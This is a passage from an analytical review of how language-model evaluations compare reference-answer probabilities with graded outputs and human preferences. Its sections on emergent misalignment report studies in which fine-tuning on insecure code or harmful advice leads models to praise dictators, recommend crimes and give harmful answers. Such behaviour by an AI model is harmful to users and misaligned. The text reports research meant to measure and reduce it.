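With k = 1, this is the share of questions on which the most probable first token stays the same. The second dataset in the table, MCF, has a false alternative for each fact, which makes it possible to measure ranking accuracy. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Unedited model | Strongest protection | Weakest protection |
|---|---|---|---|
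| MCF, ranking accuracy | 89.3 | 89.7 | 87.1 |
| MCF, same first token | 100 | 95.4 | 74.1 |
| ZsRE, reference tokens matched | 38.5 | 39.4 | 42.9 |
| ZsRE, same first token | 100 | 82.6 | 29.4 |

The scores based on reference answers barely changed, and on ZsRE the score was higher after the more disruptive edit than before any edit. Another method, RLedit, changed the most probable first token on 98 percent of the ZsRE questions, but the share of matching reference tokens fell only from 38.6 to 36.7 percent.

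Reference scoring can be more sensitive than this. These two scores discard most of the information in the probabilities, since one records only which answer ranks higher and the other only whether each token ranks first. The average margin might have moved much more. The first-token measure also counts a model as changed if it used to begin with "Hugo Weaving" and now begins with "The actor Hugo Weaving", although the fact has survived. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single position misses much of what happens when a model writes. They also validated their measures against the strength of the protective term, not against graded answers, so the experiment shows that the measures respond to the edit but doesn't show how many facts a user would find damaged.

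Liu and colleagues also compared ten editing methods on both datasets. Rankings by first-token agreement were almost the same on the two datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.97, while rankings by the reference-based scores had a correlation of −0.09. This difference is harder to interpret because ZsRE has no false alternatives, so the −0.09 is a correlation between token matching on ZsRE and ranking accuracy on the other dataset.

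### Steering

Steering changes a model's internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), for example, averages the difference in activations between prompts that end in a desired answer and prompts that end in an undesired one. Adding this average to the model's activations in later runs should push it towards the desired behaviour.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* that a good test of steering should resemble open-ended use, take the model's probabilities into account, allow comparisons between behaviours and include the unsteered model as a baseline. They support the first two requirements with examples from Llama 2 7B Chat.

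In one example, researchers steered the model to be corrigible, meaning willing to let people change it, and asked whether it would authorise a more formal tone. When the prompt offered "yes" and "no" as options, the model chose yes. Without the options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone "without proper authorization", a refusal that a test scoring only the options would not have detected.

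In the other example, the probabilities showed an effect that was not visible in the written answer. The researchers steered the model towards short-term thinking and asked whether it wanted a new car now or a better one in a year. The model wrote that it preferred the "latter option", so steering seemed to have failed. But at the word that decided the answer, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39. Adding "shorter", "short" and a few rarer words brings the total for short-term choices to about 0.56, so the model was more likely to make a short-term choice than the one it wrote. Without steering, none of its ten most probable words expressed a short-term choice. Sampling the answer 50 times would also have shown the effect, so the example is a better argument against judging a model by one answer than against grading written answers.

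For their own test, Pres and colleagues had GPT-4 write two continuations for each of 50 open-ended prompts per behaviour, one that matched the behaviour and one that opposed it. They measured how steering changed the log-likelihood of each, after rescaling, and focused on the cases in which the unsteered model showed the weakest preference for the desired behaviour. These are the average changes for the hardest quarter:

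| Method and aim | Rise in matching continuations | Fall in opposing continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention, truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| CAA, less hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CAA, corrigibility | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| CAA, short-term thinking | −0.02 | 0.05 |

Inference-time intervention shifts selected parts of the model along a direction associated with truthful answers. It worked as intended, making the wanted answers more probable and the opposing ones less probable. Steering towards short-term thinking made both kinds of answer less probable, the opposing ones more so. The margin between the two would have improved by 0.03, even though the wanted answers had become less likely. Reporting the two changes separately makes that drop visible.

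The prompts in this test look like real conversations, but GPT-4 wrote the continuations, and Llama 2 might never produce anything like them. Pres and colleagues admit that their requirement of open-ended generation is therefore "not fully satisfied". They consider this less serious because they compare the same continuations before and after steering. That comparison cancels much of the effect of unfamiliar wording, but a shift in the probability of GPT-4's sentences may not carry over to the sentences Llama 2 writes, and they didn't grade a large set of steered answers to check. Their conclusion that some steering methods work less well than reported is based mostly on reference answers.

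### Insecure code and a gradient

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code could make it praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course.

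Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for this difference in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion parameters. The main measure was a margin with the opposite sign to the one used so far:

M = log P(misaligned answer | prompt) − log P(aligned answer | prompt)

A rise in M therefore means the model has moved towards misalignment. The test set has 195 pairs of answers to 75 prompts. For each prompt, Nadaf sampled 96 answers from three models that other researchers had made misaligned, had a judge grade them, and paired clearly misaligned answers with clearly aligned ones of similar length. Both answers in a pair come from the same set of models, so the margin doesn't simply measure how those models' writing style differs from the original model's.

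Nadaf then asked which way the very first step of training would push the margin. Let u be the direction of that step, which for the optimiser in question depends only on the sign of each parameter's gradient. The reading for one pair is

R = ∇M · u

where ∇M lists how M changes with each parameter. If R is positive, the step makes the misaligned answer more probable relative to the aligned one. On average over the 75 prompts, R was higher for insecure code than for the same code with the teaching frame, by 1.3 million nats per unit step (95 percent interval 0.7 to 1.9 million). The figure is huge because a unit step moves every trained parameter by one, far more than any real step does. The difference was positive for 69 percent of the prompts, but it was only about 7 percent of the average reading.

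Nadaf also trained the models for about 375 steps and graded 400 answers from each version, 50 for each of the eight questions commonly used in this research. None of the original model's answers were misaligned. The share of misaligned answers was 1.8 to 5.2 percent for the versions trained on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 percent for those trained with the teaching frame. If anything, this is the reverse of the expected order.

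Nadaf gives three reasons for relying on the margin here. First, the judge used only about ten different values on its 100-point scale, so the number of answers scoring below 30 mostly reflects how often it gave one particular score. Second, the graded answers didn't separate insecure code from the teaching version. Third, the margin has a gradient, unlike a count of graded answers, so only the margin allows a measurement at the first step. Nadaf adds in an appendix that a rate of zero in 400 answers leaves nothing to compare at the starting point, and that comparing two fixed answers to the same prompt removes differences in difficulty and topic.

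The argument about gradients is sound, since no number of graded answers could replace that measurement. The argument that the graded answers failed to separate the two versions is weaker, because that failure counts against grading only if the versions behave differently, and the small difference at the first step may never have led to different behaviour. The two measurements also come from different times, one at the start of training and the other at the end, and Nadaf reports that both kinds of training raised the average margin.

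A positive gradient reading does not indicate that the training data is harmful. On a scale that ignores gradient size, the first training step scored 0.023 on ordinary harmless chat, 0.019 on insecure code, and 0.032 on insecure code with the link between prompts and answers broken. The only evidence for an effect of intent comes from comparing the same code under two framings.

Length is another reason to distrust the margin's absolute level. Nadaf summed the log-probabilities and allowed the two answers to differ by up to 96 tokens. At one nat per token, that difference alone could be worth 96 nats, which is larger than the original model's average margin of 79 nats in favour of the aligned answers (−79). Comparing the same pairs before and after training largely avoids this problem.

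### A margin near zero and frequent misalignment

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, provide a rare case in which researchers measured margins and graded written answers on the same prompts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. Their margin also subtracts the aligned answer's score from the misaligned one's, but it uses the average log-probability per token. On nine prompts, with 16 written answers to each, the results were:

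| Training data | Average margin per token | Misaligned among 144 written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | −0.009 | 38.9% |
| Financial | 0.013 | 50.7% |
| Sports | −0.022 | 41.7% |

These models wrote harmful answers 39 to 51 percent of the time, even though their margins suggest no preference for such answers. A margin of zero is a poor threshold for safety, because a model that is equally likely to write a harmful or a harmless answer will still write harmful ones half the time.

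The averages also hide large differences between prompts. For the medical model, the margin ranged from −0.33 to 0.62 across prompts, but the positive and negative margins mostly cancelled out in the average. Averaging over tokens also makes small margins look less important than they are. On a 200-token answer, a margin of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 4 nats, which makes one answer about 55 times as probable as the other.

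The change in the margin during fine-tuning was much more informative than its level. On 50 other pairs, the margin rose by an average of 0.41 to 0.47, depending on the model, and it rose on at least 49 pairs for each model. These increases correctly show that training moved all three models towards misalignment. They are less useful for measuring how far each model moved, because they are nearly the same and, as Haseeb and Tahir write, the measure "does not directly estimate generated misalignment". The medical model also wrote all the reference answers, so the measure may favour that model's style.

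In a further experiment, Haseeb and Tahir identified a few attention heads, components that pass information between tokens, that seemed to contribute to the misalignment, and replaced their outputs with those of the original model. Replacing five heads lowered the share of misaligned answers by 16 points for the medical model, 31 for sports and 38 for finance. Replacing the three heads common to all the models lowered the margins by 0.057, 0.100 and 0.120 respectively. The models with larger drops on one measure also had larger drops on the other. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the two measures change together, because the order of three models would match by chance one time in six and the sets of heads weren't identical.

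### Four ways to run the same benchmark

A benchmark that offers both kinds of measurement on shared material could settle some of these questions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, introduce EMERGE, which covers eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, from deception to discrimination, with 3,202 test items. Its software supports four modes:

- In free-form mode, the model writes an answer and one or more judges grade it.
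- In A/B choice, the prompt lists an aligned and a misaligned answer in random order, and the program compares the probabilities of the two letters.
- In sequence mode, the program compares the average log-probability per token of the two complete answers.
- In pivotal-token mode, the model receives the beginning of an answer, and the program compares the first tokens of an aligned and a misaligned ending.

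A pivotal-token test might begin the answer with "If you find a wallet, you should" and compare the probabilities of "return" and "keep" as the next word. This works like the near-identical pairs described earlier, and it assumes the model would have begun its answer that way.

Domingues and colleagues used only the free-form mode for their results, so they can't say how often the modes agree. They fine-tuned eight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on each of 13 datasets and sampled ten answers per prompt. Their results are still relevant to Nadaf's missing difference, because they suggest that the choice of questions can hide an effect. They measure the shift in a behaviour as

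shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so a rise from 10 to 26 percent is a shift of about 0.18. On average, the models trained on insecure code scored 0.00 on the same eight questions that Nadaf used for grading, yet their shift in discrimination was 0.18. An evaluator who found no misalignment with the eight questions could have found some by asking different ones, without using reference answers at all.

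EMERGE also reduces the problem of judges that use only a few round numbers. It averages all the scores the judge might have written, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the single score the judge writes. If a judge gives 20 a probability of 0.6 and 40 a probability of 0.4, the answer's score is 28. A small change in these probabilities then changes the score only slightly, instead of sometimes moving it from one round number to the next. The benchmark still loses some information when it counts all answers below 30 as misaligned.

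### When reference scoring is more sensitive

Rare behaviour is the clearest case for reference answers. If a model gives a misaligned answer with probability p, the chance of seeing none in 400 independent attempts is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰. Setting this to 5 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/400) ≈ 0.0075

Finding no misaligned answers in 400 rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 0.75 percent. The true rate could still be 0.5 percent, which would mean 5,000 misaligned answers in a million conversations. Nadaf's 400 answers came from only eight questions, so the limit applies only to those questions.

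Detecting a change in a rare behaviour is even harder. An evaluator would need about 23,500 graded answers from each model to have an 80 percent chance of telling a rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.2 percent. A margin avoids this problem because it rises by 0.69 whenever a misaligned answer becomes twice as probable relative to an aligned one, whether the misaligned answer's initial probability was one in ten or one in a trillion.

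Using the same pairs for both measurements makes the comparison more precise, just as comparing two models question by question does. Nadaf's measurements for the two kinds of training had a correlation of 0.99 across prompts. With that correlation and equal spread, the standard error of the difference is a tenth of what it would be with separate sets of prompts. This precision made it possible to detect a 7 percent difference despite the large variation among pairs.

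Reference scoring is more sensitive than judging the model's own answers when the behaviour is rare, the change is small and the evaluator scores the same pairs each time. The evaluator needs to keep the size of the margin between the two scores in each pair, which ranking accuracy ignores. The reference answers also need to resemble what the model might write, or the test may detect changes that never affect users.

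Grading written answers is sensitive enough to detect large effects. Nadaf found a set of directions in the model's activations that seem to underlie the misaligned behaviour, and removed them throughout training. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero across 2,100 graded answers.

### Why a shift isn't a rate

The same shift in margin can mean very different things, depending on where the model started. Suppose a model can give only two answers to a prompt, one misaligned and one aligned. The probability of the misaligned one is then 1 / (1 + e⁻ᴹ), and a rise of 5 nats has these effects:

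| Margin before | Margin after | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −5 | 0.005% | 0.7% |
| −2.5 | 2.5 | 8% | 92% |
| 5 | 10 | 99.3% | 99.995% |

Most tests with 100 written answers would not detect the shift in the first row, while the shift in the second row would greatly change what the model writes. Real models can give many other answers, so even knowing the starting margin isn't enough to calculate the rate. Preference training can widen the margin while making the model refuse far fewer unsafe requests, as happened in the DPO experiments.

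Nadaf compares two versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one trained on harmful data from four topics and the other on the same amount of harmless data, also from four topics. The table shows how much the average log-probability changed from its value before training, and the share of misaligned answers among the 670 graded for each training run. The two approximate figures are calculated from differences that Nadaf reports.

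| Training data | Misaligned reference answers | Aligned reference answers | Margin | Misaligned written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +128.2 | +83.9 | +44.3 | 26.9% |
| Harmless | +115.2 | about +77 | about +38 | 1.0% |

Harmless training raised the probability of the misaligned answers 90 percent as much as harmful training did, but it hardly changed how often the model wrote misaligned answers. Calibrating the margin on the harmful model, and assuming that the rate grows in proportion to the shift, would have led to a prediction of about 23 percent for the harmless one. Nadaf hasn't identified why the probability of the aligned answers also rose so much. Both kinds of training may have made the model more familiar with short advice of this type, whatever its content.

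The choice between the full margin and its misaligned half can reverse a conclusion. Nadaf compared the model trained on all four harmful topics together with one made by merging four models, each trained on one topic. The misaligned answers gained 12.6 nats more in the jointly trained model than in the merged one. The aligned answers gained even more, so the jointly trained model's full margin was 9.2 nats lower. Nadaf chose the misaligned half as the main measure before the experiment. That protects against picking the more convenient result afterwards, but it doesn't show which measure predicts behaviour better.

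Rates based on graded answers also depend on how the answers are counted. Nadaf counted the same 700 answers from one steered model in three ways, varying whether to average by prompt and whether to include answers on topics close to the training data, and found that 45.4, 50.4 or 58.3 percent were misaligned. Still, each figure measures how often the model wrote something the judge considered misaligned, and a change in nats can't be converted into such a figure without grading some of the model's own answers.

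## What human readers prefer

Judge models or programs graded most of the written answers described so far. Studies that compare a model's probabilities with people's reactions are rarer, and most date from 2020 to 2023. In one, the probability that models gave to human-written text predicted people's ratings almost perfectly. In others, quality improved while that probability fell.

### Hand-written pairs and live conversations

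In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used both kinds of test on one family of models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. For reference scoring, they wrote around 200 pairs of answers, about 50 each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other behaviour. They ranked the answers by mutual information because the two answers in many pairs differed greatly in length.

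The models did best on honesty. Askell and colleagues found this "a bit ironic", because the same models made up information when people talked to them.

Much of the disagreement comes from what the honesty pairs measured. Askell and colleagues say the pairs tested a mixture of accuracy, a preference for humble wording, recognising when another source would be more useful than a language model, and unwillingness to give inaccurate information. A model can do well on all of these if it knows many facts and has learned that good answers tend to sound modest. But whether an answer is honest also depends on what the model knows. A fixed pair gives "I'm not sure" the same label whether the model doesn't know the answer or is evading a question it could answer. The researchers call this a major weakness of their test.

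A pair of answers leaves out everything else a model could write, which probably matters here too. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to book a flight. The model may give "I can't book flights" a higher probability than one particular false confirmation, but still write some false confirmation most of the time because there are so many possible ones. The honesty score is also rather imprecise, since its margin of error can reach 14 points with about 50 pairs.

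The same paper also reports a disagreement over harmful text. Without special instructions, larger models did somewhat better on the pairs overall. But when the models continued 1,000 opening phrases from a public collection, the larger ones wrote more toxic text, according to an automatic classifier. The researchers then added a long prompt with 14 sample conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. With this prompt, larger models again did better on the pairs and also wrote less toxic text. So the two measures agreed only when the models had the prompt. The comparison is loose, since the pairs cover far more than toxicity.

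Askell and colleagues had contractors ask for help with any task they liked. Two models replied to each message, and the contractors picked the more helpful and honest reply, making about 6,000 choices in total. The researchers converted these choices into scores in the Elo system, which is used in chess and in which a model with a 100-point lead wins 64 percent of the time. The scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, then hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion.

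The researchers don't believe that the two largest models were equally good. They think the contractors saw no difference because of limited training and an incentive to finish quickly. If they are right, a reference test that did find a difference could still be correct. The human comparisons can't explain the honesty result, because each verdict covered helpfulness and honesty together. A contractor who didn't check the facts could also have preferred a reply that contained a plausible but made-up claim.

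### Perplexity and conversation

Studies of conversation often report perplexity, which has this formula:

perplexity = exp( −log P(y | x) / m )

The perplexity of the four-token helium answer is exp(2.41 / 4), or 1.83. The model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1.83 equally probable tokens at each step. Lower perplexity is better, and the minimum is 1.

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) found that perplexity was very closely related to human ratings. They trained many versions of Meena, a Google chatbot, on the same social media conversations, varying the size, architecture and length of training. Crowd workers labelled each reply as sensible or not and, if sensible, as specific to the conversation or not. Each version's score was the average of the percentage of replies labelled sensible and the percentage labelled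 specific.

In one test, the versions replied to 1,477 prepared conversations. In the other, workers had 100 open-ended conversations with each version. Perplexity explained 94 percent of the variation in scores across versions in the first test and 93 percent in the second. The best version had a perplexity of 10.2 and scored 72 percent, while people scored 86 percent.

All versions used the same decoding setting. Tuning the decoding and adding a filter raised the best version's score to 79 percent, although neither change affects perplexity. The scores also depended on what the workers were asked. They judged a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" to be sensible 70 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot. DialoGPT scored higher only on the question about specificity.

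### Fine-tuning that raises both perplexity and quality

The relation reversed during fine-tuning in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. The researchers trained GPT-3 for 16 passes through answers written by contractors. The loss on held-out answers, which is their average negative log-probability, got worse after the first pass, but further passes still improved both human preference ratings and the scores of a reward model. OpenAI therefore chose the final version by reward-model score.

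Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) saw the same thing in *LIMA* when they fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully selected examples. As training continued, the model's own answers improved even though its perplexity rose on 2,000 held-out answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The researchers first noticed this by reading the model's answers. They then had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6, and the published curve shows those grades. They chose the final model by hand from versions saved between the 5th and 10th passes through the training data, using 50 prompts.

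The pattern also appears in agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) describes training agents on a stronger model's demonstrations. In 10 of 11 runs, the loss on demonstrations of 818 held-out tasks was lowest after the first pass. But the version that completed the most tasks always came from the third pass or later.

Perplexity can rise while the answers improve. Suppose that at some point in an answer, two wordings are equally good and equally common in the reference answers, and a third is bad.

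| | First good wording | Second good wording | Bad wording | Perplexity on the references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| Later | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 4.6 |

The later model writes the bad wording only 1 percent of the time, down from 20 percent. But its perplexity is higher, because half of the references use the second wording, and the model now gives that wording a probability of 0.05. Training repeatedly on a small set of examples tends to make a model overconfident in this way. A reader sees only one answer, so they have no reason to mind that the model would almost never have chosen the other wording.

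The Meena versions differed in more basic ways. A bigger or better-designed model predicts people's replies more accurately and is probably also better at following a conversation, so both measures improve. Model size had a similar effect in the preference-training experiments by Rafailov and colleagues. This explanation fits the studies, but none of them tested it.

Perplexity is not always a reliable way to compare models. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), a base model was fine-tuned from successive points in its original training. Versions from later in training had a lower loss on held-out conversations of the kind used for fine-tuning. Yet the later versions were about equally good as chat models, with automatically judged win rates of nearly 50 percent against the final version. By contrast, *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning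 Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) covers over 1,000 fine-tuned models and reports that perplexity consistently predicts how effective fine-tuning is on benchmarks, though benchmark scores don't measure reader preferences.

A higher loss can also be a sign that a model will gain less from further training, even when its graded answers are improving. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that more passes through the fine-tuning data kept raising models' scores while the loss on held-out examples climbed, but that the models with high losses gained less from the reinforcement learning that followed. Developers who plan to stop after fine-tuning should therefore trust the graded answers, but those who plan further training should also look at the loss.

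### The likelihood trap

So far the reference text has stayed the same while the models varied. Researchers have also kept the model the same and varied the text, and they found that people prefer texts to which the model gives more probability, but only up to a point.

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) gave a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 the first 20 words of a text and had it write exactly 30 more tokens. Crowd workers rated 100 of these continuations, chosen to cover a wide range of probabilities, on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Average quality rose with log-probability up to about −58 (a perplexity of about 7 for 30 tokens) and then fell. Zhang and colleagues call this decline the likelihood trap.

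One prompt in the study is about a company that changed its phone menu to make customers send email. GPT-2's continuation with a log-probability of −229 was a jumble of names and stray letters. The one at −86 was a reasonable sentence about the company making excuses, and the one at −23 just repeated the prompt. Repetition is easy to predict, so repetitive text can have a very high probability and still be useless.

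The chatbot Meena also gave repetitive replies when they were chosen for high probability. Adiwardana and colleagues asked it "Why do you like the ocean?" and used beam search to find highly probable replies. The top one was "Why don't you like the ocean?", and most of the others were variations on "I don't like the ocean, I love it". Ordinary sampling gave less probable replies about snorkelling, fish and living in California.

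On some prompts, ordinary sampling rarely produces text above the turning point, where human ratings fall as probability rises. For one prompt, fewer than 0.5 percent of GPT-2's samples were above it, but for others nearly half were. This helps explain why Meena's usual method of sampling 20 replies and keeping the most probable one worked. The method is sensible as long as nearly all the samples are below the turning point, where ratings rise with probability.

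Zhang and colleagues also tried to exploit the curve with a new decoding method, which discarded every text above the turning point and favoured the most probable of the rest. It did worse than all the standard methods they tested. In a follow-up experiment, workers compared pairs of texts with the same total log-probability, one written at temperature 0.7 and the other by plain sampling. They clearly preferred the texts written at temperature 0.7, so the texts differed in something readers care about that total probability does not measure.

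The ratings were noisy. When five workers judged the same pairs, their agreement was only 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Separate groups of workers still reached consistent conclusions about the decoding methods, so the averages are more trustworthy than any single rating.

### Typical text

*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation that starts with a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, yet nobody would expect to see it. People expect about 60 heads and 40 tails, although any particular sequence with that split is 11 million times less probable than all heads.

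In information theory, the negative log-probability of a text is its information content:

I(y) = −log P(y)

Suppose a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is flipped 100 times. The most likely sequence is all heads, and its information content, or negative log probability, is 51 nats. A sequence with 60 heads contains 67 nats, which is also the average over all sequences, called the entropy. Meister and colleagues propose that text seems human when its information content is close to the entropy of the model's distribution. Text with much less information seems dull, and text with much more is hard to follow.

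The researchers tested this on stories by GPT-2 and news summaries by another model, BART. Five people rated each text from 0 to 7 on two qualities, such as fluency and naturalness. The ratings covered more than 3,000 texts from several decoding methods as well as human-written references. To estimate the entropy for each prompt, the researchers drew 100 samples from the model.

For the stories, texts with information content within one standard deviation of the entropy had significantly higher ratings than those outside that range. The worst-rated texts mostly had too little information, meaning they were too probable. Raters ranked the human references first or tied for first 63 percent of the time, and the information content of these references clustered around the entropy.

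This supports only one side of the hypothesis. Most decoding methods favour probable text, so fewer than 5 percent of the texts had much more information than average, and Meister and colleagues had little evidence about improbable text. Zhang and colleagues did collect ratings for improbable text, and these fell as expected.

Whether the margin in reference scoring favours the chosen answer depends on what is wrong with the rejected one. The chosen answer will usually be more probable than an incoherent answer, but a bland or repetitive answer can be more probable than the chosen one. Both studies used models that hadn't been through preference training, so the turning point could be different for a current chatbot. Shi and colleagues reported a similar-looking result, that the best models often gave chosen answers middling probabilities, but they varied the model and kept the answers fixed.

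### Judges that favour probable text

On average, judge models agree with people fairly well. In 50 comparisons from the LIMA study, crowd workers agreed with one another 82 percent of the time and with GPT-4 78 percent of the time, with half a point given when only one of the two called a tie. But a judge can agree with people this often and still make errors that are all in the same direction.

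Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, found that language models used as judges tend to overrate probable text. They had a judge rate texts that people had already rated, put both scores on the same scale, and subtracted the human score from the judge's. They measured bias as the rank correlation between this difference and the text's log-probability. The correlation is positive if the judge overrates probable text and zero if its errors are unrelated to probability.

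| Judge | Turning data into sentences | Correcting grammar |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.17 | 0.21 |

On the first task, the bias was stronger for relevance and coverage of the data than for fluency (0.43, 0.40 and 0.26 with GPT-3.5). This makes sense because fluent text is usually probable, but it can still leave out half the data. Showing the judge eight examples it had rated with the most bias, with its scores replaced by human ones, reduced the overall bias on this task to 0.32 for GPT-3.5 and 0.02 for Llama 2.

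A judge with this bias shares reference scoring's error of favouring probable text, so the two may agree with each other more than either agrees with people. This can happen even when the judge and the model supplying the probabilities are different. GPT-3.5's probabilities weren't available, so Ohi and colleagues used Llama 2's as an approximation and still found a clear bias. Both judges are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

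In some tasks, however, probability can be a reasonable guide to quality. *ContrastScore* (Wang, Larionov and colleagues, 2025) used it directly to grade machine translations. The log-probability that a Llama model gave to a translation, based on the source text, had an average correlation with human ratings across three language pairs of 0.57 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.47 for one with 3 billion. A translation has to match its source closely, so it leaves less room than a story does for a dull but probable answer.

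Wang and colleagues then subtracted a fraction γ of a weaker model's probability at each token:

score = sum of log | p_strong − γ p_weak |

This is meant to remove some of the preference for text that even a weak model can easily predict. With the 8-billion and 3-billion parameter models, it left the correlation at 0.57 when the evaluator was given the source, and raised it from 0.54 to 0.56 when the evaluator was given a reference translation instead. It also reduced the likelihood bias. But when the grader's score is itself a log-probability, some of that bias is built in, because the same number appears on both sides of the correlation that measures it.

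### Writing well and judging well

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, asked whether models that recognise good answers also write them. They ranked 15 models by how often GPT-4o preferred their answers to a fixed competitor's, and separately by how often they agreed with GPT-4o about which of two existing answers was better.

The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 on the Arena-Hard prompts and 0.84 on AlpacaEval. Liu and colleagues had discarded every pair on which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, which removed 51 percent of the pairs on Arena-Hard and 58 percent on AlpacaEval. Without this step, the correlation was considerably lower. GPT-4o's preferences could also have raised the correlation, because a model with similar preferences would do well in both rankings.

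A check against human votes is therefore more convincing. Liu and colleagues combined their judging test with IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions. The resulting ranking of 23 models had a correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on human votes.

This seems to contradict the finding by Tang and colleagues that models trained on fresh answers wrote better but classified the original pairs worse. However, the two studies measured different things. In the newer one, 15 models of different families and sizes read both answers and stated a verdict, which depends on their general ability to compare. Tang and colleagues used the implicit reward, and their models were all the same size. A fixed set of answers can evidently be quite informative about how well a model writes, if the evaluator asks for a verdict and compares models that differ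 greatly.

### What users choose

Even a perfect imitation of human votes would reflect what voters care about. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimates what that is from 128,317 English-language votes on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The votes cover 105 models and date from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. A judge model rated the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of accuracy from the effects of length, formatting, tone and the model that wrote the answer.

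These are the predicted choices of a user with average tastes, leaving aside cases in which the user rejects both answers:

| First answer | Second answer | First answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 10 | Accuracy 7 | 57% |
| Accuracy 7 | Accuracy 3 | 73% |
| One standard deviation longer | Average length | 60% |
| Contains a table | No table | 54% |

In each row, the two answers are otherwise equal. Accuracy has the largest effect overall, but most of that effect comes from users avoiding bad answers. They almost never choose an answer with a score of 0, but they only mildly prefer a perfect answer to a fairly accurate one.

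Length can outweigh that mild preference for accuracy. The statistical model adds up effects on a logarithmic scale, where losing three points of accuracy lowers the total by 0.29 and one standard deviation of extra length raises it by 0.39. An answer that scores 7 and is one standard deviation longer should therefore beat a perfect one about 52 percent of the time. If an expert labelled such a pair by accuracy, a model with the right margin would match the expert's label but not the preference of a narrow majority of users.

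Accuracy may seem to matter little to voters for several reasons. Users may not notice errors, since many ask questions because they don't know the answer. The accuracy scores also contain mistakes. A second judge put an estimated 81 percent of answers in the same broad group (low, middle or high), and the two judges often disagreed about the middle of the scale. Random scoring errors would tend to make accuracy look less important than it is. People also choose whether to vote, and Arena's voters may differ from other users.

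The averages also hide large differences between people. An estimated 16 percent of users give accuracy no weight, though the judge's errors could again account for part of that figure. Nine percent prefer shorter answers, 42 percent prefer answers without tables, and 46 percent dislike emoji.

Fradkin and colleagues simulated a service that picks the best of ten models' answers for each user and prompt, to see how much these differences matter. Its choices won 65 percent of comparisons with a service that always used Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model in the set. When it chose using the prompt but not the user's tastes, it won only 54 percent. The models the personalised service chose had an average benchmark score of 63, compared with 70 for Gemini. These win rates are predictions from the fitted tastes, and no new users voted on the results. They still suggest that in many pairs, the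 chosen answer depends on the reader.
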